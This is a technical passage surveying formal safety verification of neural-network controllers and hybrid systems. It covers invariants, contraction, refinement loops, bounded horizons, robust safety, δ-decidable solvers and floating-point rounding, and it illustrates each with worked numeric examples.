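With a suitable invariant, a verifier needs to check only one step. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) proves safety for any number of control cycles by checking a single pass through the network. Even a one-step check can take hours or time out. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, reduced the time to seconds by splitting the check into smaller problems.

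A probabilistic version exists for controllers with noisy observations. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) uses a non-negative function B that is at least 1 on every bad state. On average, B may rise by at most c in one step and must not rise over any k steps. The probability of staying safe forever from a state s is then at least

1 − k·B(s) − k(k − 1)c/2.

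For k = 3, B(s) = 0.01 and c = 0.005, this gives 95.5%.

### Returning to a set already covered

A tool can also extend a bounded check by testing whether the reachable set returns to states already covered. In the first worked example, the initial set is [0, 1) and the bad states start at 2. The first step takes the initial set to (0.5, 1.5], and the second takes it back to [0, 1). The two sets then alternate forever, and neither contains a bad state.

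If a tool computes each set from the previous one and the latest set lies inside the union of the earlier ones, that union is an invariant, even when the sets are over-approximations. A tool that computes several steps at once should instead check that the latest set lies inside the initial set, because its intermediate sets may contain states whose successors it never computed.

The check can fail on simple systems. Under ReLU(x/2), initial states in [1, 2] move to [0.5, 1], then to [0.25, 0.5], and so on, reaching new states at every step. If the tool starts from the larger interval [0, 2], the first step leads to [0, 1], which the starting interval already contains.

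### Contraction

Suppose a network has a fixed point c, and each step multiplies the distance to c by at most 0.8 for every state in the ball of radius 1 around c. A run that starts in this ball is within 0.8ᵗ of c after t steps. This bound is 0.107 after 10 steps and 0.086 after 11, so from step 11 onward every run stays within 0.1 of c. If no bad states lie within 0.1 of c, the tool only has to check steps 0 to 10 to prove safety for all time. If the whole ball contains no bad states, the contraction alone proves safety.

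For a ReLU network, it is enough to show that no linear piece in the ball stretches any vector by a factor of more than 0.8. Multiplying per-layer bounds is quicker but can give a factor above 1 even when the whole network contracts.

The number of steps depends strongly on the factor. With 0.99 instead of 0.8, it takes 230 steps to get within 0.1 of c, and a network with 64 units would have 14,720 ReLUs when unrolled that far. If disturbances can add an error of 0.01 at each step, the bound on the distance approaches 0.05, and runs starting in the ball are within 0.1 of c after 14 steps instead of 11. With an error of 0.02 per step, the bound approaches 0.1 but stays above it, so the argument fails.

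### A refinement loop for unlimited time

Frehse and colleagues present a method for hybrid automata with affine dynamics in which the refinement loop also searches for a returning set. The method divides time into intervals and encloses the states reachable during each interval in a polyhedron whose faces have prescribed directions. If an enclosure touches the bad set, the loop adds face directions or splits time intervals until it refutes the counterexample. If the enclosures avoid the bad set but have not yet returned to a covered set, the loop extends the time horizon.

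A space-time interpolant is the proof that refutes a counterexample. It consists of shorter time intervals and, for each interval, half-spaces that contain the reachable states but exclude the bad ones. The loop takes its new face directions from these half-spaces. A new direction tightens the existing polyhedra without adding abstract states, whereas splitting a time interval can add them.

In the paper's example, runs spiral outward around the point (2, 2), and the bad set is a box centered on that point. With a fixed octagonal shape, the refinement loop avoids the box once the time intervals are 1/64 of a unit long, but it never finds a returning set. With directions from interpolants, intervals of 1/16 are enough, and the enclosure returns to the initial polyhedron at time 6.25, after about one turn. This polyhedron must be unbounded, because the flow multiplies areas by about 3.5 in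 that time, and a bounded polygon cannot contain a set of larger area.

The method proved all 16 benchmark instances safe for unlimited time after 7 to 16 counterexamples each. An oscillator with 10 variables took 158 seconds. The bounded tools Flow* and SpaceEx needed 9.1 and 0.36 seconds for the same system, but covered only 4 time units and 10 switches.

Frehse and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may not terminate. It also doesn't apply directly to the networks from *Neural Abstractions*. Although these networks are affine in each region, they include a disturbance, and Frehse and colleagues leave nondeterministic dynamics to future work.

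In *Verifying reinforcement learning up to infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) also construct polyhedra that form an invariant and enclose all reachable states of a system with a neural controller. They argue that checks over a finite time are of limited use for systems that run indefinitely.

### Where the horizon comes from

Many tasks end, however, as when an aircraft lands, a car finishes parking, or a battery runs out. If every run lasts at most T steps, proving safety for T steps is enough. Requiring an invariant could rule out a controller because of states it will never have time to reach.

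This argument holds only if the horizon is as long as the task. A ten-minute flight with ten control decisions per second has 6,000 steps, and unrolling a network with 64 units over all of them gives 384,000 ReLUs. The cart example covers four transitions, or 0.4 seconds, and nothing about the carts suggests that their task ends then. Amir and colleagues call the assumption of very short runs a severe limitation of their earlier tool, since real executions are often infinite or have many steps. These examples show that a horizon can be much shorter than the system's intended use, though they don't show how most researchers choose their horizons.

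Training can create a similar problem, because reinforcement learning often cuts off each episode after a fixed number of steps and the controller is not trained on later ones. A safety check with the same horizon would miss those later steps too. Bacci and colleagues present their method as a test of whether a controller still works beyond the length of its training episodes.

A finite horizon is justified when the task itself sets it and the system reliably stops or hands over control at the end. If the horizon was simply the longest the computer could handle, the result is still useful for finding early failures, but it should not count as a safety proof for the full task. When a task repeats, as when a robot parks, leaves and parks again, a proof for one round extends to any number of rounds only if every round ends in a state from which the next is allowed to start.

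## Stopping at a finite precision

A refinement loop can also stop because its user limits how precisely it works. The table compares four such cutoffs.

| Cutoff | If no counterexample remains | If a counterexample remains |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cell size | safe | unknown, but the safety margin may be smaller than a cell |
| Maximum number of refinements | safe | unknown |
| Numerical tolerance δ in the solver | safe | unsafe after some change of size δ |
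| Finite-precision arithmetic in the model | safe in that arithmetic | unsafe in that arithmetic, if validation confirms the run |

The first three leave the system unchanged, and the abstraction still includes all its transitions, so a "safe" verdict remains correct. Finite-precision arithmetic replaces the system with a different one, which can be unsafe when the original is safe, or vice versa.

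A cap on refinements limits effort but doesn't guarantee any particular precision. When Peper and colleagues' loop reaches its preset limit, the cells on the path can still be large, so the result doesn't show how close the system comes to the bad set. Clarke and colleagues' cruise-control proof took 46 counterexamples, so a cap of 40 would have produced an "unknown" instead.

### Halving a number

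The one-neuron network ReLU(x/2) halves any non-negative number. Suppose the state starts at x = 1 and the bad set is the interval [0, δ]. After k steps the state is 2⁻ᵏ, so the system is unsafe for every δ above 0. The run enters the bad set after 10 steps if δ is 0.001 and after 20 steps if δ is 0.000001. If δ is 0, the only bad state is 0, which the run never reaches, so the system is safe.

No finite set of closed cells (cells that include their borders) can prove this. The run visits infinitely many points, so at least one cell contains infinitely many of them. Those points approach 0, and a closed cell contains every point that its members approach. The cell therefore contains the bad state 0, and the abstraction has a path into it. Smaller cells only delay the step at which the run enters the cell next to 0, from step 10 with cells of width 0.001 to step 20 with cells of width one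 millionth.

Two cells are enough if one contains only 0 and the other contains all positive numbers, because half of a positive number is positive. But this proof needs a tool that can distinguish 0 from every positive number, however small, which a numerical method with any error cannot do.

Peper and colleagues encountered a similar limit with a linear system that spirals into the point (5, 5). However small the cells are, the one containing this point has a transition to itself, and no check can show that every run leaves it. The self-loop caused no problem in their example because the point lies inside the goal region.

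### Robust safety

In a run with noise ε, the starting point may shift by up to ε, and every later state may differ by up to ε from the one the map computes. A system is robustly safe if, for some ε above 0, no run with noise ε reaches the bad set.

The halving system with δ = 0 is safe but not robustly safe. Once the state is at most 2ε, its half is at most ε, and the noise can move it to 0. If the map x/2 is instead defined on all real numbers and the bad states are x ≤ −0.1, the system is robustly safe. Noise can then push the state towards −2ε but not past it, so the system stays safe for every ε below 0.05.

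Under this definition, the minimum cell size can be interpreted as a noise level. If a counterexample remains on a grid with cells of width w and exact transitions, then some run with noise w ends in the bad set. Each transition in the counterexample comes from a state in one cell whose successor lies in the next. These states, in order, followed by a bad state from the last cell, form the run. Each state after the first shares a cell with the true successor of the one before it, so the two are at most w apart.

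A grid of width w proves safety whenever the system is safe with noise w. A tool that keeps halving all its cells will therefore eventually stop on every robustly safe system with a bounded state space. Box enclosures change the noise bound, but the guarantee still holds. In the tent map, where layer-by-layer boxes are up to 6 times as wide as the cell, a counterexample corresponds to a run with noise of up to 7w.

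For continuous maps on a closed, bounded state space, with closed initial and bad sets, the converse also holds. If closed cells prove safety, the images of the reachable cells touch no unreachable cell. Closed, bounded sets that do not touch are a positive distance apart, so sufficiently small noise cannot carry a run out of the reachable cells. Finitely many closed cells can therefore prove such a system safe exactly when it is robustly safe.

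A refinement loop can run forever even when the system is robustly safe. The neuron ReLU(2x − 1), with initial states from 0.5 to 0.9 and bad states from 2 upward, is safe with noise of up to 0.05. Fifty cells of width 0.04 between 0 and 2, plus one for the bad states, are enough to prove it. Yet the backward loop never stopped on this system, because it kept splitting cells near 1 and left the others coarse. Also halving every cell periodically, say after every hundred counterexamples, would restore the guarantee of termination for robustly safe systems, but the number of cells would grow exponentially with the dimension.

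Robust safety is not necessary for every proof, either. The tent map that starts at 2/3 is not robustly safe, but forward splitting proved it safe in one refinement by giving the point 2/3 its own cell, which required exact arithmetic.

### A solver with a tolerance

*δ-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) builds the tolerance into the solver. The input is a logical sentence made of inequalities between computable functions, which a program can approximate to any accuracy. These functions include polynomials, exponentials, sines and the solutions of many differential equations. The δ-weakening of a sentence replaces each condition t ≥ 0 with t ≥ −δ, and each t > 0 with t > −δ.

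For the sentence "some run reaches the bad set", the algorithm always stops with one of two answers:

- The sentence is false, so the system is safe.
- The δ-weakening is true, so the system is unsafe once the conditions are relaxed by δ.

*δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (Gao, Kong and colleagues, 2014) calls these answers "safe" and "δ-unsafe" and provides a tool, dReach, that computes them.

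The algorithm reduces the sentence to one number by replacing "and" with a minimum, "or" with a maximum, "there exists" with a maximum over the variable's range, and "for all" with a minimum over that range. If this number is positive, the sentence is true. The algorithm computes the number with an error below about δ/4 and checks whether the estimate is at least about δ/2.

For the halving system, the sentence "the state stays above 0 for T steps" evaluates to 2⁻ᵀ. With δ = 0.001, the threshold is 0.0005 and the error is below 0.00025.

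| Horizon T | True value | Possible estimates | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.00073 to 0.00123 | safe |
| 11 | 0.00049 | 0.00024 to 0.00074 | either |
| 12 | 0.00024 | 0 to 0.00049 | δ-unsafe |

The system is safe in all three rows. But relaxing the condition by 0.001 enlarges the bad set from 0 to [0, 0.001], which the run enters at step 10, so "δ-unsafe" is also correct in all three. The answers have to overlap because no algorithm can always tell whether a number it can only approximate is exactly 0 or slightly above it. With enough accuracy, though, it can establish at least one of two facts: that the number is above 0, or that it is below δ.

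### Why the theorem needs bounds

Every variable in the sentence must have a bounded range. Gao, Avigad and Clarke show why with a number a that is 0 if a certain program never halts, and positive but possibly tiny if it does. If x may be arbitrarily large, the sentence "there is an x with a·x = 1" is true exactly when the program halts. A small tolerance does not help, because a·x is either always 0 or can equal 1. Bounding x removes this problem, because a·x can then no longer reach 1 when a is tiny.

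An unlimited horizon causes the same difficulty, because repeated doubling can magnify any difference. Gao, Kong and colleagues therefore require a bounded state space, a maximum number of mode switches and a maximum time between them. A "safe" verdict from dReach has the same caveats as any other bounded-horizon verdict.

Within these limits, the tolerance makes it possible to handle tanh activations and differential equations, which are obstacles for exact methods, because approximations are enough. If a sentence's only quantifier is "there exists" and it uses functions such as exponentials and sines, its δ-decision problem is NP-complete. With differential equations that satisfy a Lipschitz condition, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. These results assume a limit on how many times a function is nested inside itself, so they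 don't automatically cover a long unrolled network written as one formula.

The effect of the tolerance δ also depends on how the sentence is written, so δ is not a distance in the state space. The conditions −x ≥ 0 and −1000x ≥ 0 are equivalent, but with δ = 0.001 the first relaxes to x ≤ 0.001 and the second to x ≤ 0.000001.

The encoding of the dynamics matters even more. If the sentence has a separate variable for each step, the tolerance applies to every equation between consecutive steps. For a map that doubles distances, errors of 0.001 per step can add up to 0.001 × (2²⁰ − 1), or about 1,049, after 20 steps. For a map that halves distances, the total stays below 0.002. A "δ-unsafe" verdict with δ = 0.001 can therefore mean that the system comes close to an unsafe state, or it can be almost no evidence that it does.

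### Deciding robust systems without a horizon

Repeated halving confirms that a robustly safe system is safe, and for many classes a plain search finds every unsafe run. For those classes, running the two in parallel decides every instance that is either unsafe or robustly safe.

In *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems* (2001), Asarin and Bouajjani proved a result of this kind for Turing machines, piecewise-affine maps, linear hybrid automata and systems with piecewise-constant velocities. Reachability is decidable if the states that a system can reach at every positive noise level, however small, are exactly the states it can reach without noise. The halving system doesn't meet this condition, because it can reach 0 at every positive noise level but not without noise.

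*Noisy Turing Machines* credits the older idea of infinitesimal noise to Anuj Puri, who used it for timed automata. Martin Fränzle then applied a version of it to hybrid systems in *Analysis of hybrid systems*, which gives a procedure for confirming that linear and polynomial hybrid systems are safe. The procedure can fail only when safety depends on the absence of noise, a case he considers pathological. In 2014 Stefan Ratschan proved that the safety of nonlinear hybrid systems is quasi-decidable, meaning that an algorithm exists that stops with the right answer on every robust instance but may run forever on the others. A δ-decision procedure always stops, but it can return "δ-unsafe" for a safe system.

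*Differential Equations as Fixpoints and Games* (2025) proves that proof search determines whether a robust safety property of a polynomial differential equation holds or fails up to a fixed time. Proof search also decides robust reachability properties.

*Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2026) drops the time limit, but only for showing that a system is unsafe. It defines a statement as robust if it uses strict inequalities in what it claims and non-strict ones in what it assumes. Its proof system can prove every true robust statement that a hybrid system reaches some target, with no limit on the number of loop iterations. When the target is the bad set, such a proof shows that the system is unsafe.

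Statements that a loop stays safe forever are not included. A loop can count through all the natural numbers, so such a statement can express that a property holds for every number, and no proof system can prove all the true statements of this form. The halving system also shows why strict inequalities are not enough here. Its state satisfies the strict condition "the state is always above 0" by some margin at each step, but no single margin works for all steps.

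The result also depends on how noise is defined. Gao, Kong and colleagues point out that Thomas Henzinger and Jean-François Raskin's slightly different notion of robustness does not improve decidability.

### How much memory the precision requires

In *Measuring the robustness of dynamical systems*, Blanc and Bournez want to extend these results from what is computable to how much computation it takes. They aim to quantify robustness in a way that characterizes FPSPACE, the class of functions computable with a polynomial amount of memory.

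If a system is safe with noise 2⁻ᵖ, then a grid with p binary digits per coordinate is precise enough, which gives 2ᵖⁿ cells in n dimensions. A search can check whether a path leads from one cell to another without storing all the cells. It tries every cell as a midpoint and checks the two halves of the path the same way, one after the other, reusing the same memory. It only has to store one midpoint for each level of halving, so it needs memory for roughly pn midpoints with pn digits each.

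For p = 20 and n = 3, the grid has 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) cells, but this search needs to store only a few thousand bits, plus the memory needed to compute transitions. It would still take impractically long because it repeats the same checks many times.

### Do non-robust systems matter?

One response is that a system without a safety margin is a bad design, so it doesn't matter if a tool fails on it. This is why Clarke and colleagues recommend a redesign when their tightest method cannot refute an alarm. Gao, Kong and colleagues argue that small disturbances are unavoidable in physical systems, so a δ-unsafe system should count as unsafe if δ is reasonable. An exact method would report that the halving system is safe without warning that it comes arbitrarily close to the bad state.

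A controller also cannot verify that a real variable exactly equals a given value, because it would have to check infinitely many digits. Abou El Wafa and Platzer, who make this point, suggest testing whether the variable lies within 0.1 of the value instead. Jha similarly replaces exact comparisons with small intervals.

These arguments are good reasons to prefer designs with a margin, but weaker reasons to ignore the systems on which a loop fails to stop.

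Some ordinary models are not robustly safe. Suppose part of a recurrent network stores a value and copies it unchanged from step to step. If the value starts at 0 and the bad states begin at 1, the model is safe. But with noise of one millionth per step, always in the same direction, the value reaches 1 after a million steps. A frictionless pendulum can gain energy in the same way. Calling such models pathological seems wrong, particularly when the task lasts only a thousand steps and the noise could move the value by at most 0.001. For these systems, requiring a safety margin over a realistic horizon is more useful than requiring one forever.

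The margin is also unknown beforehand. Asarin and Bouajjani prove that their perturbed reachability relation can encode any problem whose "no" answers are semi-decidable, so no algorithm can decide in general whether a piecewise-affine map is robustly safe. This means no computable formula gives a positive lower bound on the margin of every robustly safe map. Otherwise, a tool could build a grid at that width, and any remaining counterexample would show that the map is not robustly safe. So while a loop is still running, its user can't tell whether the margin is small or zero.

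A known margin can still be too small to use. In a three-dimensional state space one unit wide, a margin of one millionth requires 10¹⁸ cells.

Checking robustness directly is no easier. Gao, Avigad and Clarke prove that if truth is undecidable for a class of sentences, so is δ-robustness. They call a sentence δ-robust if it is true or if its δ-weakening is false. A test for robustness would therefore also decide truth, because every sentence that fails the test is false and the algorithm above can decide every sentence that passes.

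However, δ-robustness is decidable if the exact problem is, as it is for ReLU networks over a bounded horizon, because δ-robustness is a logical sentence of the same kind. For timed automata, *Robust safety of timed automata* gives an algorithm that needs no bound on the horizon and decides whether the guards can widen and the clocks can drift by some positive amount without the automaton ever reaching a bad state.

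A tool may fail to refute an alarm because its enclosures are loose, as enclosures of neural networks often are, even when the margin is not slim. Clarke and colleagues infer a slim margin only when the enclosures are tight. Engineers should therefore check whether a tighter method or smaller cells remove the alarm before they redesign a controller. If the alarm remains on cells no wider than w, with exact transitions, some run with noise w reaches the bad set, and the case for a redesign is much stronger.

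### When the model has finite precision

A floating-point number has a limited number of digits and an exponent. A quantized network stores its numbers as small integers, often with 8 bits. If the entire state consists of such values, the state space is finite, and the termination argument for integer states applies.

Three 32-bit variables have 2⁹⁶ combined values, or about 7.9 × 10²⁸. A program that checked a billion states per second would need about 2.5 trillion years. With 8 bits per variable, there are only 2²⁴ states, or about 16.8 million, and a computer can try them all. This advantage disappears as the dimension grows, since twelve 8-bit variables again have 2⁹⁶ combinations. Quantizing a controller also leaves the plant's position and speed as real numbers.

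A proof about the real-valued model can fail for the deployed one. In standard single precision, the smallest positive number is 2⁻¹⁴⁹. The halving system reaches it at step 149, and at step 150 the result rounds to 0, which is the bad state. In double precision, the system reaches 0 at step 1,075. Some processors save time by treating very small numbers as 0, and on these the single-precision run fails at step 127.

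The rounding rule alone can determine whether a system is safe. Suppose the state is stored as a multiple of 1/256. After eight steps it is 1/256, and the next exact result is halfway between 0 and 1/256. If the hardware rounds halves down, the state becomes 0 and the system is unsafe at step 9. If it rounds halves up, the state stays at 1/256 forever and the system is safe. Rounding can also make an unsafe system look safe. The counter machine, for example, reaches its bad set in exact arithmetic but gets stuck in double precision.

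Researchers have demonstrated such failures for single passes through a network. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found inputs on which a network's computed output violated a property that a verifier had reported as proved. In 2025 Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity built networks that detect the precision and order of the operations on the machine that runs them, and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier the researchers tested gave wrong results for these networks.

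The order of additions can change a floating-point result. In single precision, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterward gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A verifier that correctly bounds the exact sum can therefore still be wrong about what the hardware outputs. The 2025 networks were designed to exploit this, so they show that the guarantees can fail, but not that ordinary trained networks often violate them.

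A safety margin gives some protection against rounding errors, since they are a form of noise. Adding 64 products in single precision causes an error of at most about 0.0004, whatever the order of addition, if their absolute values total at most 100. If the rounding errors of all layers together change the next state by less than the system's margin, the real-valued proof also covers the deployed system. The halving system has no margin, so its proof does not extend to its deployed version.

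### Should the model's own error set the tolerance?

A network trained to predict a physical system has prediction error, often much larger than rounding error. Suppose its one-step prediction is never off by more than 0.01. The real system then behaves like the network with noise of at most 0.01 at each step, so a proof that allows for this much noise also holds for the real system.

To get such a proof, the tool must widen the image of every cell by 0.01 before it computes the transitions. Using cells of width 0.01 is not enough. Suppose the map leaves x unchanged and the cells are 0 ≤ x < 1 and 1 ≤ x < 2, which are much wider than 0.01. Without widening the images, the tool can prove that a run never gets from the first cell to the second, but an error of 0.01 can carry a state across the border.

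The prediction error is more useful as a lower limit on the cell size. If a counterexample remains when cells are no wider than 0.01 and transitions are exact, some run with noise 0.01 reaches the bad set. The analyst then cannot rule out that the real system also reaches it, and smaller cells would only help determine whether the network does.

However, allowing for the error can make a proof impossible. If the network stretches distances by a factor of 1.5 at each step, errors of 0.01 per step can add up to 1.13 after ten steps. In a state space one unit wide, an error that large may leave no useful property that can be proved.

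The larger problem is that an upper limit on the error is rarely available. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) states that the mismatch between a learned model and the true system "remains difficult to quantify". Tests usually report an average error. A model with an average error of 0.01 might be off by 0.5 in one case out of a hundred and by 0.005 in the others. Verification considers every state a run can reach, including regions with little training data, where large errors are more likely. A tolerance based on the average would therefore be too small for the states with large errors.

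None of this applies to a neural controller itself, because a controller does not predict anything. Its weights define what it does, apart from rounding. In a system with a neural controller, the tolerance should come from errors in the plant's equations and the sensors.
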